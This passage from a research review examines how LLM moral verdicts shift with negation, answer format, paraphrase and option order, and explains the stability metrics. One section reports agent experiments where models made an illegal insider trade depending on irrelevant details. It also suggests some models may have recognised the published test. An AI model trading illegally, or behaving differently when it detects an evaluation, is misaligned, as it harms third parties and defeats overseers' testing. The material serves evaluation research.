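Lee and colleagues used a language model to rewrite each scenario in two frames, like the two default questions about the injured deer. A model then answered both versions while playing five philosophical characters: a utilitarian, a Kantian, an Aristotelian, a care ethicist and a contractualist. They kept a scenario if at least two characters consistently favoured opposite outcomes. This left 218 of the 657 scenarios they had rewritten properly.

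Eight models then answered the 218 pairs without playing a character. On average, they chose inaction both times in about 30% of pairs, ranging from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The average was 12% in a random sample of the scenarios that Lee and colleagues had left out. Omission bias therefore seems most common where moral theories disagree, which is also where people are most likely to want advice.

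The lean towards inaction, or towards "no", is real, although random answers could produce some of these pairs. A model that said no 55% of the time, regardless of the question, would choose inaction twice in 30% of pairs and action twice in 20%. But seven of the eight models chose action twice in less than 9% of pairs.

The test can't distinguish a dislike of acting from a preference for the word "no", because "no" meant inaction in both frames. The same is true of the first and third rows of the table about the roommate, where respondents with either bias give identical answers. Some of what Lee and colleagues measured as omission bias may therefore be yes-no bias.

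A low rate of omission bias doesn't guarantee stability either. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but its preferred outcome still changed in 29% of pairs, mostly because it chose action in both frames in 23%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had more omission bias (11%) but was more consistent overall, changing its preferred outcome in about 16% of pairs.

### Adding the word "not"

Elkins and Chun, in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, used a smaller edit and more recent models. They wrote 14 dilemmas in seven fields, including medicine, finance and the military. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a shop that would be easy to rob.

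Each model was given the dilemma and a proposal, and had to agree or disagree with the proposal. The proposal came in four framings, and each model answered each framing 30 times at a temperature of 0.7. The 16 models were eight commercial models from US companies (in the GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1 series), four Chinese models and four small open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

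To compare the framings, Elkins and Chun converted every answer into a position on the action. Agreeing that the repairman should rob the shop counts as endorsing the robbery, and so does disagreeing that he should not rob it. The table gives the average endorsement rates across all 14 dilemmas, with the wording from the repairman dilemma as an example.

| Proposal | Small open models | US commercial | Chinese |
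|---|---|---|---|
| He should rob the shop | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| He should not rob the shop | 77% | 34% | 21% |
| He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the shop | 31% | 32% | 39% |
| He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the shop | 100% | 57% | 44% |

Their Negation Sensitivity Index is the highest of the four rates minus the lowest. Calculated from the averages in the table, it would be 0.76 for the small open models, 0.32 for the US ones and 0.23 for the Chinese ones. The third and fourth proposals mention the goal and add a condition, as well as adding or removing "not". If only the first two proposals count, the index falls to 0.53, 0.09 and 0.16, respectively.

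A second measure keeps track of the direction of the error. Let p₀ be the rate at which a model agrees that someone should do something, and p₁ the rate at which it agrees that they should not. A coherent model that agrees with the first 30% of the time should agree with the second 70% of the time, so

p₀ + p₁ − 1

should be zero. A negative value means that the model rejects both proposals too often, and a positive value means that it accepts both too often. The small open models agreed with each proposal only about a quarter of the time, which gives −0.54. The US models scored −0.08 and the Chinese ones +0.16.

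A person can reject both proposals without contradiction if they think the action is permissible but not required. But two trained annotators coded 198 of the responses and found that view in only one.

The near-zero value for the US models makes them look more stable than they were, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Adding "not" raised their endorsement from 40% to 98% in the robbery dilemma, but lowered the commercial models' endorsement from 41% to 7% in the medical dilemmas. A model can therefore be incoherent in each dilemma and still average close to the coherent value.

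Results for individual models support the claim that framing affects recent ones. The index over all four framings was 0.71 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.42 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.37 for GPT-5.2. It was lowest for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, at 0.18 each. In simulations with sampling noise but no framing effect, the index was always lower than that of any of the 16 models.

#### What the models meant by "disagree"

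Elkins and Chun suggest that models may match on words such as "rob" without processing the "not". Such a model would agree equally often that someone should do something and that they should not. The small open models' averages fit this pattern, but their answers to the two dilemmas for which the paper gives detailed rates do not. In the robbery dilemma, the small models agreed with "should" 52% of the time and never agreed with "should not". In a dilemma about firing on a building that shelters both terrorists and civilians, they always agreed that the soldier should fire and always disagreed that he should not. Elkins and Chun describe the second result as ignoring the negation, although it is perfectly coherent by their own measure.

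Many of the reversals have a simpler explanation. The model had to answer "agree" or "disagree", but the prompt did not specify with what. A model that opposed the robbery might answer "disagree" to either proposal, meaning that it disagreed with robbing the shop. If the proposal was "he should not rob the shop", the scoring would count that answer as support for the robbery.

The human coding suggests that something like this happened often. The annotators read each response, including the reasons, and recorded its position. Of the 102 responses that the agree-or-disagree measure counted as endorsements, 39 (38%) were not endorsements. In 25 of those, the reasoning opposed the action, and most of the rest were undecided or refusals. The error rate ranged from zero among the nine endorsements coded under the plain "should" proposal to 46% under the fourth.

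When humans coded the responses, endorsement across all models was 34% for "should", 26% for "should not" and 42% for the fourth proposal. The 8-point drop from "should" to "should not" is much smaller than the small models' 53-point change, and it runs in the opposite direction. These figures are rough, because fewer than 50 of the coded responses came from the two framings without "not". They also pool all the models and dilemmas, so opposite reversals could cancel out. But Elkins and Chun attribute most of the dramatic figures to the agree-or-disagree measure, which counted opposition and refusal as support.

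Requiring models to give the decision before the reasons probably made their verdicts more sensitive to how the question was put. Language models write in order, so one that isn't using a reasoning mode has to produce its decision before it has written anything about the case. Elkins and Chun therefore measured immediate choices. The reasons contradicted the decision in 13% of the coded responses, and in 32% of those from small open models. Letting the models reason first might have prevented such contradictions.

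So the study is weak evidence that a "not" changes models' views on robbery, but much better evidence that a recorded answer can't be taken at face value. A company that logs only the decisions and a reviewer who reads only the explanations would draw opposite conclusions about some of these responses, and neither would have reason to suspect a problem. The wording also affected how often pairs of models agreed, from 73% of the time when the proposal used "should" to 59% when it used "should not", so whether two models appear to share values depends partly on which wording the evaluator picked.

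### Agents that must act

A critic could attribute much of what Cheung and colleagues found, and what Elkins and Chun found, to the answer format. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) avoided yes-no questions. The researchers put nine models in the role of an agent (a system that can take actions with software tools) and recorded what each model did.

Libert and colleagues gave models three scenarios. In the first, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. An engineer wants it to intervene, but its instructions say to wait for a manager's approval. In the second, a technical-support agent has instructions to recommend upgrades to customers on unsuitable plans, and the customer is a confused elderly person who has already declined an upgrade because of the cost. In the third, a prospective customer of a financial service asks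 what happens to their data. The agent must choose between answering directly and linking to the privacy policy, which is the preferred option in its instructions. The researchers consider both options defensible in each case, so they did not score which one a model chose.

Each scenario had five paraphrases at each of five levels of stakes. In the leak scenario, for instance, the stakes ranged from a contained breach to one that would poison a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. Each model ran every combination 100 times at a temperature of 0.7, or 2,500 runs per scenario. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

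#### The stability score

At a given level of stakes, each paraphrase has a verdict rate, the share of its 100 runs in which the model took the action. If the wording doesn't matter, the five rates should be the same apart from sampling noise. Libert and colleagues compute the variance of the five rates around their mean, s², and subtract the variance that noise alone would produce, which is p̄(1 − p̄)/100 for a mean rate of p̄. If the result is negative, they treat it as zero. The score for one level of stakes is then

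S = 1 − √((s² − noise) / 0.30).

The 0.30 is the largest variance five rates can have, reached when three are at one extreme and two at the other. A score of 1 means the wording had no detectable effect, and 0 means the verdict depended entirely on the wording.

Suppose the rates for the five paraphrases are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.58. The squared deviations add up to 0.768, and dividing by 4 gives a variance of 0.192. The noise term is 0.58 × 0.42 / 100, or about 0.002. Subtracting this from the variance leaves 0.190, which is 63% of the maximum. The square root of 0.63 is about 0.79, so the stability score is about 0.2.

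This measure is stricter than the one Scherrer and colleagues used for MoralChoice, on which the same five rates would score 0.49. It can still understate how much wording affects a model at some levels of stakes, because Libert and colleagues calculate the full score by averaging the variances over all five levels before taking the square root. A model with these rates at one level and no effect of wording at the other four would score 0.64.

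A researcher who ran only the first paraphrase 100 times would report a rate of 90% with a standard error of 3 points, but the rates for the five wordings have a standard deviation of 44 points.

#### Spreads of up to 99 points

For each model, Libert and colleagues report the largest paraphrase spread (the gap between the highest and lowest rates across five paraphrases) among 15 combinations of scenario and stakes. It was 99 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 97 for GPT-5.4. It exceeded 50 points for eight of the nine models and reached 46 for the ninth, Mistral Large. These maximums are not typical, but chance can't account for them. If wording had no effect, a spread would average about 12 points at most with 100 runs per paraphrase.

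A model could be steady in one scenario and not in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told the prospective customer about the data policy in nearly every run, whatever the wording or the sensitivity of the data, so its 99-point spread must come from one of the other two scenarios. Libert and colleagues also combined stability with three other properties into a single score, where 1 is perfect: whether the verdict rate moves in one direction as the stakes rise, how far that rate is from 50%, and whether the model takes an option that everyone involved wants and permits. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 for the chemical leak and 0.21 for the data question, so testing it only on the leak would have been badly misleading.

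The middle property is Libert and colleagues' version of decisiveness, and on the data question six of the nine models scored below 0.20 for it. The researchers average over the paraphrases before calculating it, so a low score may come from indecision or from strong reactions to the wording. Their conclusion that the same prompt produces opposite verdicts about half the time therefore doesn't follow. The model in the worked example gives the same verdict in 90% of runs under any one wording, yet its decisiveness would be only 0.03.

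The paraphrases are less tightly controlled than Elkins and Chun's one-word change. Libert and colleagues rewrote each scenario completely while keeping the numbers and, in their judgment, every morally relevant feature, but they do not report having independent readers check this. A rewrite might have made the engineer sound more desperate or the manager's rule more binding, which could change even a careful reader's verdict.

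An appendix partly addresses this worry. It uses an older test in which a model can trade on inside information, and varies one kind of detail at a time, such as the company's name, the names of the software tools or the wording of the messages. Each version ran 300 times. The rate at which the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 made the illegal trade ranged from 0% to 88.7% depending on the company's name, a detail that few, if any, moral theories would count as relevant. Repeating an identical set of 300 runs changed the rate by only 3 to 10 percentage points. Across the models, changing the company's name had a moderate effect, and changing the wording had the largest effect of any single kind of change.

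Three models in that appendix, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B, never made the trade in any of 27,000 runs. Either they firmly reject insider trading or their training taught them to recognise this published test. The data fit both explanations, which is why Libert and colleagues wrote new scenarios for the main experiment. But if the models do firmly reject insider trading, the claim that a single answer reveals little is too broad, because one refusal from GPT-5 would have been a very good guide to its other answers.

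### A hidden policy or none

Libert and colleagues describe two ways to interpret their results. A model may have a policy, meaning a settled way of getting from situations to verdicts, which the wording obscures. Its verdicts would then scatter around a real value, like readings from a faulty instrument. Alternatively, the model may have no such policy and decide simply by responding to the wording, since a language model predicts the next token from all the text before it, including the morally irrelevant parts.

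A model with a fairly clear policy could produce a spread of 99 points, so the spread doesn't by itself establish the second interpretation. Suppose an agent recommends an upgrade whenever it is priced below $10 a month under one wording and below $12 under another. At $11, the agent never recommends the upgrade under the first wording and always does under the second. The spread is 100 points, even though both wordings lead to the same verdict at any price below $10 and at $12 or more. Something like this may have happened with the elderly customer. Averaged over wordings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time when it was cheapest and 2% when it was most expensive, so the model was certainly responding to the price.

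In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario, the verdict rate stayed level or moved almost entirely in one direction as the stakes changed. Libert and colleagues accept that the models have recognisable preferences, but argue that a systematic preference combined with random variation is not yet a coherent policy.

The two interpretations lead to different remedies. If a policy exists, developers could train models to give the same verdict across paraphrases, and evaluators could estimate the policy by averaging verdicts over many wordings. If none exists, Libert and colleagues think no training on a model's outputs could fully solve the problem, and safety would have to come from restricting where and how people use the model.

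Three scripted scenarios, each with a single two-way choice, are too few to decide between these, and Libert and colleagues present their scores as a demonstration of the method. A more direct test would average a model's answers over one set of wordings and check how well that average predicts its answers to another set, or to the same dilemma in another format. If a hidden policy exists, the predictions should be good even when the individual answers disagree.

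## The case that answer formats distort a steadier judgment

A model can answer "no" to both a question and its reverse even if its underlying judgment of the case is the same each time. On the third view, this is common because the required answer format distorts a fairly steady judgment. If so, a model's average answers in one format should predict its answers in a very different one.

Huang tested this with 20 dilemmas, nearly all copied word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials. Their subjects include sacrificing some people to save others, redistributing money and assisting a suicide. In each, the cost-benefit option does some harm or breaks a moral rule for the greater good, and the rule option does not. Ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models answered, eight of them at more than one reasoning setting, for a total of 23 configurations and 1.35 million calls. Some models refused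 to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results cover the other 18.

### Three explanations for one "no"

Suppose a model has to answer "yes or no" when asked whether it approves of having the friend kill the injured deer, and it answers "no". If it also answers "no" when asked whether it opposes the killing, something other than its judgment of the killing must be affecting its answers. The cause could be a bias towards the word "no", towards the last option listed, or towards rejecting whatever a question proposes, and these two answers don't show which.

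The remedy depends on the cause. Presenting the options in both orders and averaging the results would cancel a position effect. Replacing "yes" and "no" with letters would remove a bias toward either word, but neither change would stop a model from rejecting every proposal.

### Estimating the stance from ratings

To find out what a model favours without asking for a yes or a no, Huang had it rate one option at a time. The 24 versions of the prompt varied the scale (0 to 10 or 0 to 100), which end of it was favourable, the wording (whether the option was acceptable, was right or should be done) and which of the two options the model rated. After rescaling every rating to run from 0 to 1, Huang calculated

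θ = average rating of the cost-benefit option − average rating of the rule option.

If a model's scores average 0.7 for killing the deer and 0.4 for leaving it alone, θ is the difference, 0.3. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 is a tie. Huang calls this instrument the graded ruler.

Every rating came from a separate call, so a model could not have adjusted one rating to fit another. Even so, equivalent versions gave similar estimates of θ, with a spread of 0.10 to 0.21 depending on the configuration, while the dilemmas covered at least 1.35 of the scale's 2 points. The ratings also showed real differences between models. On a dilemma set in Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash scored +0.99 in favour of the sacrifice, while most of the other models scored well below zero. Gemini's written reasons and free-text answers also favoured the sacrifice, so it had not simply misread the scale.

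Format affected the ratings too. In the typical configuration, about 90% of the variation between versions came from the versions themselves and 10% from sampling. But the distortion was small compared with that seen when the same models had to answer yes or no.

### Separating the stance from the pull of the format

Huang analysed the yes-no answers in pairs. Let p₊ be the probability that a model endorses the cost-benefit option when doing so means saying "yes", as in "Do you approve?". Let p₋ be the probability that it endorses the same option when doing so means saying "no", as in "Do you oppose?". Then

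z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋.

A preference for the option raises both p₊ and p₋, so it changes z and cancels out of b. A pull toward "no" lowers p₊ and raises p₋, so it changes b and, if the two changes are equal, cancels out of z. Suppose a model says "yes" 20% of the time when asked if it approves of killing the deer (p₊ = 0.2), and "no" 90% of the time when asked if it opposes killing the deer (p₋ = 0.9). Then z is 0.1, a slight preference for killing the deer, and b is −0.7, a strong pull toward "no".

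More simply, b is twice the share of "yes" answers across the two questions, minus one. The model in the example said "yes" 20% of the time to one question and 10% to the other, which averages 15%, and 2 × 0.15 − 1 is −0.7. A model with no pull toward either word would say "yes" half the time. Elkins and Chun calculated the same quantity for "should" and "should not".

#### The word and its place on the page

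So far b mixes the pull of a word with the pull of its position. To separate them, Huang asked each pair of questions twice, once with "yes" printed first and once with "no" printed first:

word effect = (b with "yes" first + b with "no" first) / 2

position effect = (b with "yes" first − b with "no" first) / 2.

The word and position effects add up to b with "yes" first, which is what an ordinary test measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking had the largest bias in the study, at −0.91, with −0.70 from the word and −0.21 from the position. A negative position effect is a pull toward the option printed last. The model answered "yes" only about 5% of the time when "yes" came first, and about 26% of the time when "no" came first, where b works out at −0.48. Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking was similar, with −0.40 from the word and −0.33 from the position.

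Sonnet's figures need some caution because it often did not reply with one word as instructed, and only 43% of the planned sets of four matched answers were complete.

Neutrality could also explain why a model rejects both "approve" and "oppose", since someone who is neutral about killing the deer could truthfully say they do neither. Huang replies that models nearly always picked a side when they answered in their own words, but this is weak evidence, since at least one of those prompts told the model that it must decide. Better evidence is that Sonnet 4.5 stopped rejecting both when letters replaced "yes" and "no", whereas a neutral respondent would have continued to reject both. However, the model then leaned toward the letter B.

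#### A preference for affirmative answers

The letter questions told the model to answer, for example, "A" for yes or "B" for no. Averaging over all eight combinations of verb, letter meaning and print order cancels out any bias toward A or toward the first option. If the model still answers yes more than half the time, it is saying yes to both "approve" and "oppose". Huang calls this verdict attachment.

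GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had the most verdict attachment, at +0.42, which means that about 71% of its answers were affirmative. Replacing the letters with numbers or with plus and minus signs gave similar results. But Luna had looked almost unbiased on the ordinary yes-no questions (b = −0.08, word effect = −0.03), so an evaluator who ran only that test would have ranked it among the most coherent models. Sonnet 4.5, which had looked worst on the yes-no questions, had almost no verdict attachment (+0.04).

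Huang concludes that a yes-no test can hide a large bias, but the preference for affirming may instead arise only when the model has to translate its answer into a code. In an ordinary yes-no question the affirmative answer is always "yes", so a general preference for affirming should appear as a pull toward that word, and Luna showed none. An equally strong pull toward the word "no" could have cancelled it out, but this seems unlikely, because Luna leaned toward "I do" when the labels were "I do" and "I do not".

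Another experiment also suggests that the bias depends on the details of the test. Instead of changing "approve" to "oppose", Huang rewrote the whole question to ask about the other option, as Cheung and colleagues had done. Luna's verdict attachment with the letters fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. Its word effect on ordinary yes-no questions grew in size, from −0.03 to −0.29. The +0.42 therefore describes Luna under one way of reversing a question and may not hold elsewhere.

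The same rewriting made the two Claude models more biased, with b reaching −0.94 for Haiku 4.5 and −0.96 for Sonnet 4.5. At these values a model answers "no" to nearly every question, so p₊ is close to 0, p₋ is close to 1, and z is close to 0 for every dilemma. Averaging over balanced questions can't recover a model's stance when that stance has almost no effect on its answers.

### Why a bias can disappear on easy questions

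A format that decides close calls may have no visible effect on a question the model finds easy. Huang describes this with a logistic model,

p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at x = 0. The stance θ comes from the ratings. The susceptibility m measures how far the format shifts the point at which the model is evenly split. The last parameter, s, is the width of the zone in which the model wavers. Huang calls it decisiveness, although a smaller s means a more decisive model. It measures how sharply the verdict changes as the stance crosses a tie, not simply how lopsided the answers are.

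For example, a model with m = 0.3 and s = 0.1 might slightly favour the cost-benefit option in a dilemma (θ = 0.1). When "yes" endorses that option, the model chooses it with probability σ((0.1 + 0.3) / 0.1) = σ(4) ≈ 0.98. When "no" endorses it, the probability falls to σ((0.1 − 0.3) / 0.1) = σ(−2) ≈ 0.12. The table adds two dilemmas on which the same model has a stronger view.

| Stance θ | Endorses the option when that means "yes" (p₊) | Endorses it when that means "no" (p₋) | Measured bias b |
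|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | above 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | above 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The susceptibility is the same in every row, but the model would look almost perfectly consistent on a test made up of dilemmas like the last and very inconsistent on one made up of dilemmas like the first. Some larger models may therefore flip less often partly because their views are firmer.

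Three configurations had almost no measured bias on the yes-no questions, but none is clearly robust. Gemini 3 Flash was close to a tie on only three of the 18 dilemmas, so there were few cases where a bias would have been easy to see. Claude Opus 5 at its maximum reasoning setting switched so abruptly from one verdict to the other (s = 0.03) that the fit could not determine its susceptibility to the word. The evidence is stronger for GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning, which was close to a tie on 17 dilemmas and had an estimated susceptibility of only −0.03. However, the confidence interval for that estimate runs from −0.12 to +0.09, and the model had a verdict attachment of +0.22 when it answered with letters.

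Huang also fitted the model to Claude Haiku 4.5's answers on the original dilemmas and used it to predict the word and position effects on ten new ones. Huang rated the new dilemmas with the ruler and fixed the predictions before looking at any yes-no answers. The predicted word effect was −0.44 and the observed one −0.49. For position, the figures were −0.37 and −0.32. These averages are close, but the predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for the word and 0.39 for the position. For position, assuming that the old average would carry over worked better than using the fitted model. The logistic curve explains well why biases shrink on easy questions, but on this evidence it is not a reliable way to correct a particular verdict.

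### Letting models answer in their own words

The most direct test of the third view is to drop the answer options. Huang gave the models each story and its two courses of action, and asked them in twelve different wordings to say in their own words what they would do. Separate language models then classified each reply as choosing one action, the other, or neither.

Of 23,035 replies from 21 configurations, 97.5% committed to an option according to both judge models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored, and all 159 disagreements were about whether a reply had committed at all. Huang also read 120 difficult replies without seeing the judges' labels, and only once recorded the opposite option from one of the judges.

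Huang then compared each configuration's average choice on each dilemma with the ruler. The median correlation was 0.87, and the lowest was 0.77. The free-text choices also had a median correlation of 0.87 with z, the stance from the balanced yes-no questions. Sonnet 4.5 without thinking answered "no" to almost everything, yet its free-text choices had a correlation of 0.84 with its ratings. Their correlation with its yes-no stance was only 0.70, the lowest of any configuration.

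This is the best evidence for the third view. Ratings and free text are very different formats, and we would not expect a model with no settled way of judging these cases to order them similarly in both. For these 18 dilemmas, it looks unlikely that models only react to wording, with no underlying policy, which is a possibility Libert and colleagues raised.

But a correlation of 0.87 leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained, and much of the agreement may come from dilemmas where the model strongly favors one answer. The correlation would also stay high if free text made a model more likely to favor breaking rules in every dilemma. And because Huang averaged over twelve versions of the request, the correlation doesn't measure how often two single replies would disagree.

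### More stories and other languages

Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) address some of these doubts in a larger follow-up, *Same Judgment, Different Yes*. They collected 1.1 million replies from eight models in six languages. The 105 stories ranged from acceptable conduct to clear violations, and they used 45 of the stories in all six languages. The models answered in several formats, including free sentences, sentences that had to begin with "yes" or "no", and letters that stood for explicit statements.

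Across nearly all the formats, each model ranked the stories in much the same way, with median correlations of at least 0.90. The exception was the opening word of replies to negative questions. Someone who disapproves of what a man did can begin their answer to "Do you not agree with what he did?" with either "yes" or "no" and mean the same thing. A fixed rule for scoring the opening word contradicted the rest of the model's sentence in 31% of such replies, compared with 3% for ordinary questions. The full sentences still matched the free answers closely, with a median correlation of 0.94. The models' judgments stayed the same but were scored wrongly, much as when Elkins and Chun's models answered "disagree" without making clear what they disagreed with.

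Answers given as free sentences were also more consistent. For 81% of the combinations of model, language and story, every clear answer supported the same verdict, even though the questions asked about opposite terms such as "right" and "wrong". The figure for lettered statements was 49%. This comparison somewhat favors free sentences, because the letter scores combined both orders of the options and so had more chances to include a conflicting answer. Many of the stories were also easier than the dilemmas in the earlier study.

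These newer models still showed the yes-no bias. All 48 combinations of model and language leaned toward "no" on ordinary questions. On average, a model was about 22 percentage points less likely to express a judgment when that meant saying "yes" than when it meant saying "no".

High correlations between formats could mean only that every model condemns the violations and excuses the harmless acts. So Huang and colleagues subtracted what the models had in common and compared what remained. In the lettered answers, the closest match for 39 of the 48 combinations of model and language was the same model in another language. Chance would give about five. A model's departures from the consensus are therefore fairly stable, at least in that format. When models answered in free sentences, this was true of only 15 of the 48. The researchers suggest that free sentences produced more all-or-nothing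 scores, which made models harder to tell apart, but they did not establish this.

### A pull toward "no" outside moral dilemmas

If the bias comes from the format, it should also affect questions that have nothing to do with morality. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) used legal texts to test whether models show acquiescence bias, the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey puts to them. Five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, answered nine sets of questions in English, German and Polish. Some were about legal classification, such as whether a contract clause is valid, and others were about language, such as whether a sentence is a definition.

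A neutral version of each question offered two options, such as "Valid" or "Void". Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether it disagreed. In English, every model chose the first option less often when choosing it meant saying "yes". GPT-4o chose that option 63% of the time in the neutral version but said "yes" 37% of the time. Braun concluded that models tend to answer "no" in English, whether the word expresses agreement or disagreement, but found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

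Braun's counts don't support the last part of that conclusion. A "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means the clause is valid, but Braun compared the number of these answers with how often the model had chosen the opposite option, "Void", in the neutral version. A fairer check combines the "agree" and "disagree" questions, as in Huang's pairs. A model with no bias toward "yes" or "no" would say "yes" to half of them. The table gives the shares for the 3,394 English questions.

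| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

On this measure, four of the models leaned toward "yes" and GPT-4o leaned neither way. A pull toward "no" could explain the shift away from the first option in the plain yes-no version, but so could a position effect, since the neutral version always listed that option first and may have inflated its share. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, also objects that Braun's design cannot separate a preference for a word from a tendency to agree.

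So Braun shows that the form of a question affects answers to non-moral questions, but does not show that models generally prefer "no". Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, also found that response biases were common in 12 open-weight models on yes-no and multiple-choice questions. They could correct these biases, but the correction based on answer probabilities depended on the model, dataset and prompt format. This fits Huang's view that no fixed adjustment can make a single yes-no answer a reliable measure of stance.

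### Whether newer and larger models have cleaner answers

If format biases came only from poor comprehension, they should be smallest in the newest and largest models. Huang found no such pattern. Of the 23 configurations, 20 showed some bias even after Huang corrected for the number of comparisons and excluded very small effects. Claude Opus 5 without thinking, one of the most capable models in the study, still had a word effect of −0.23. Luna was among the newest models tested.

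However, ten models from three developers are too few to rule out a trend, especially since the developers do not publish the sizes of such models. The two largest yes-no biases did belong to older models. Parikh asked 106 models to confirm everyday choices, such as a name for a cat, and found that release order predicted one kind of format effect. In five of six model families, older releases were more likely to agree when the request ended with "right?" than when it was a neutral question, and newer releases were less likely. Part of the older models' agreement came from a habit of saying "yes", which weakened when they answered with letters instead of words. But release order no longer predicted the effect when Parikh reworded the neutral question to begin "Should I go with".

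### How far the evidence reaches

The story text never changed in Huang's experiments, so the results concern only the form of the question and the answer. They don't show what would happen if someone retold the story. A model could have a stable θ for one description of the deer and a different stable θ for another. The third view is therefore compatible with much of the evidence for the second, including the large effects that Libert and colleagues found when they rewrote whole scenarios.

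The dilemmas are also well known, so the models may have seen them in training. If a model has learned a standard answer to one of them, its ratings and free-text choices could agree without showing how it would judge an unfamiliar problem.

The 1.35 million calls make the averages for these dilemmas very precise, but they don't make up for the small number of dilemmas, at most 18, behind the confidence intervals. In Huang's simulation, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so about 90% of the time. This shortfall hardly matters for an effect of −0.70, but it does matter for the many effects close to zero.

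The biases can also change over time under the same model name. Huang repeated some questions on Claude Sonnet 4.6 after seven weeks, with thinking off and the model's identifier unchanged. An order effect roughly halved, from −0.18 to −0.09, while the effect of changing "approve" to "oppose" was −0.27 both times. The order figure comes from only 11 groups of matched questions, so its exact size is uncertain.

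Earlier research suggested that models might have no steady judgment for answer formats to distort. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' answers to survey questions looked close to random after adjusting for the effects of order and labels. Huang's results are very different, perhaps because the models are newer or because moral dilemmas call for stronger views than survey questions do.

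A deeper disagreement is whether a format only distorts a judgment or helps produce it. Using stories of everyday conflict, van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that changing the task around the story reversed more verdicts than any other kind of edit. They argue that the task's structure shapes which verdict a model reaches. For example, asking for an explanation first may change the judgment itself. If it does, there is no neutral answer that averaging across formats could recover.

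## Whether option order and labels still change verdicts

Swapping two answer options is one of the smallest changes a researcher can make to a question. The story and the text of both options stay the same, so no moral theory justifies changing the verdict. An order is also hard to avoid, because whoever writes the question has to put one option first.

### How an order test works

The researcher asks the question twice, with the options swapped the second time, and counts how often the verdict reverses. With several answers in each order, the same data can separate the model's preference from the pull of position. Suppose a model chooses to have the friend kill the injured deer 80% of the time when that option comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. Then

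preference = (0.8 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.6

position effect = (0.8 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.2.

The model chooses to kill the deer slightly more than half the time, and the order of the options shifts that rate by 0.2 in either direction. This can push the rate below half, so the model's usual verdict depends on the order.

The count of reversals is less informative. One answer in each order would give different verdicts 56% of the time, but two answers in the same order would also differ 40% of the time on average. The direction of the reversals helps show the position effect. When asked once in each order, this model picks the first option both times in 48% of cases (0.8 × 0.6) and the second option both times in only 8% (0.2 × 0.4). Without a position effect, the two would be equally common.

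The average of 0.6 is only a fair estimate of the preference if position doesn't overwhelm everything else.

In *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models* (2024), Zhou, Guo and colleagues used three kinds of swap to separate the effect of an option's position from the effect of its letter. The table applies them to the deer case, where the original list is "A. Have my friend kill it. B. Leave it alone."

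| What moves | New list | A model that always picks the first line | A model that always picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text | A. Leave it alone. B. Have my friend kill it. | Verdict changes | Verdict changes |
| The letters | B. Have my friend kill it. A. Leave it alone. | Verdict stays | Verdict changes |
| Whole lines | B. Leave it alone. A. Have my friend kill it. | Verdict changes | Verdict stays |

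A test that uses only one of these swaps can therefore miss a bias completely.

### Twelve models in 2024

Zhou and colleagues tested all three swaps on ten open and two commercial models, using the MoralChoice scenarios. They took each open model's most probable answer and ran the commercial models at temperature 0, so sampling noise can't explain many of the reversals. The table shows how often some of the models kept their verdict on the ambiguous scenarios.

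| Model | Text swapped | Letters swapped | Whole lines swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 32% | 88% | 40% |
| Llama 2 13B | 19% | 11% | 90% |
| Llama 2 70B | 21% | 12% | 91% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33% | 51% | 75% |
| Llama 3 70B | 76% | 88% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 51% | 73% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 88% | 88% | 86% |

Gemma 2B mostly chose the option in a particular position, and the two Llama 2 models mostly chose a particular letter. A researcher who swapped only whole lines, keeping each letter with its option, would have ranked Llama 2 70B as more consistent than Mixtral, even though Llama 2 70B's verdicts on these scenarios depended little on what the options said.

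The choice of letters also affected consistency. When Zhou and colleagues replaced A and B with C and D, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average consistency rose from 54% to 69% on ambiguous scenarios but fell from 78% to 43% on clear ones. When the options had no letters and the model repeated the text of the one it preferred, its average consistency was 72% on ambiguous scenarios and 97% on clear ones.

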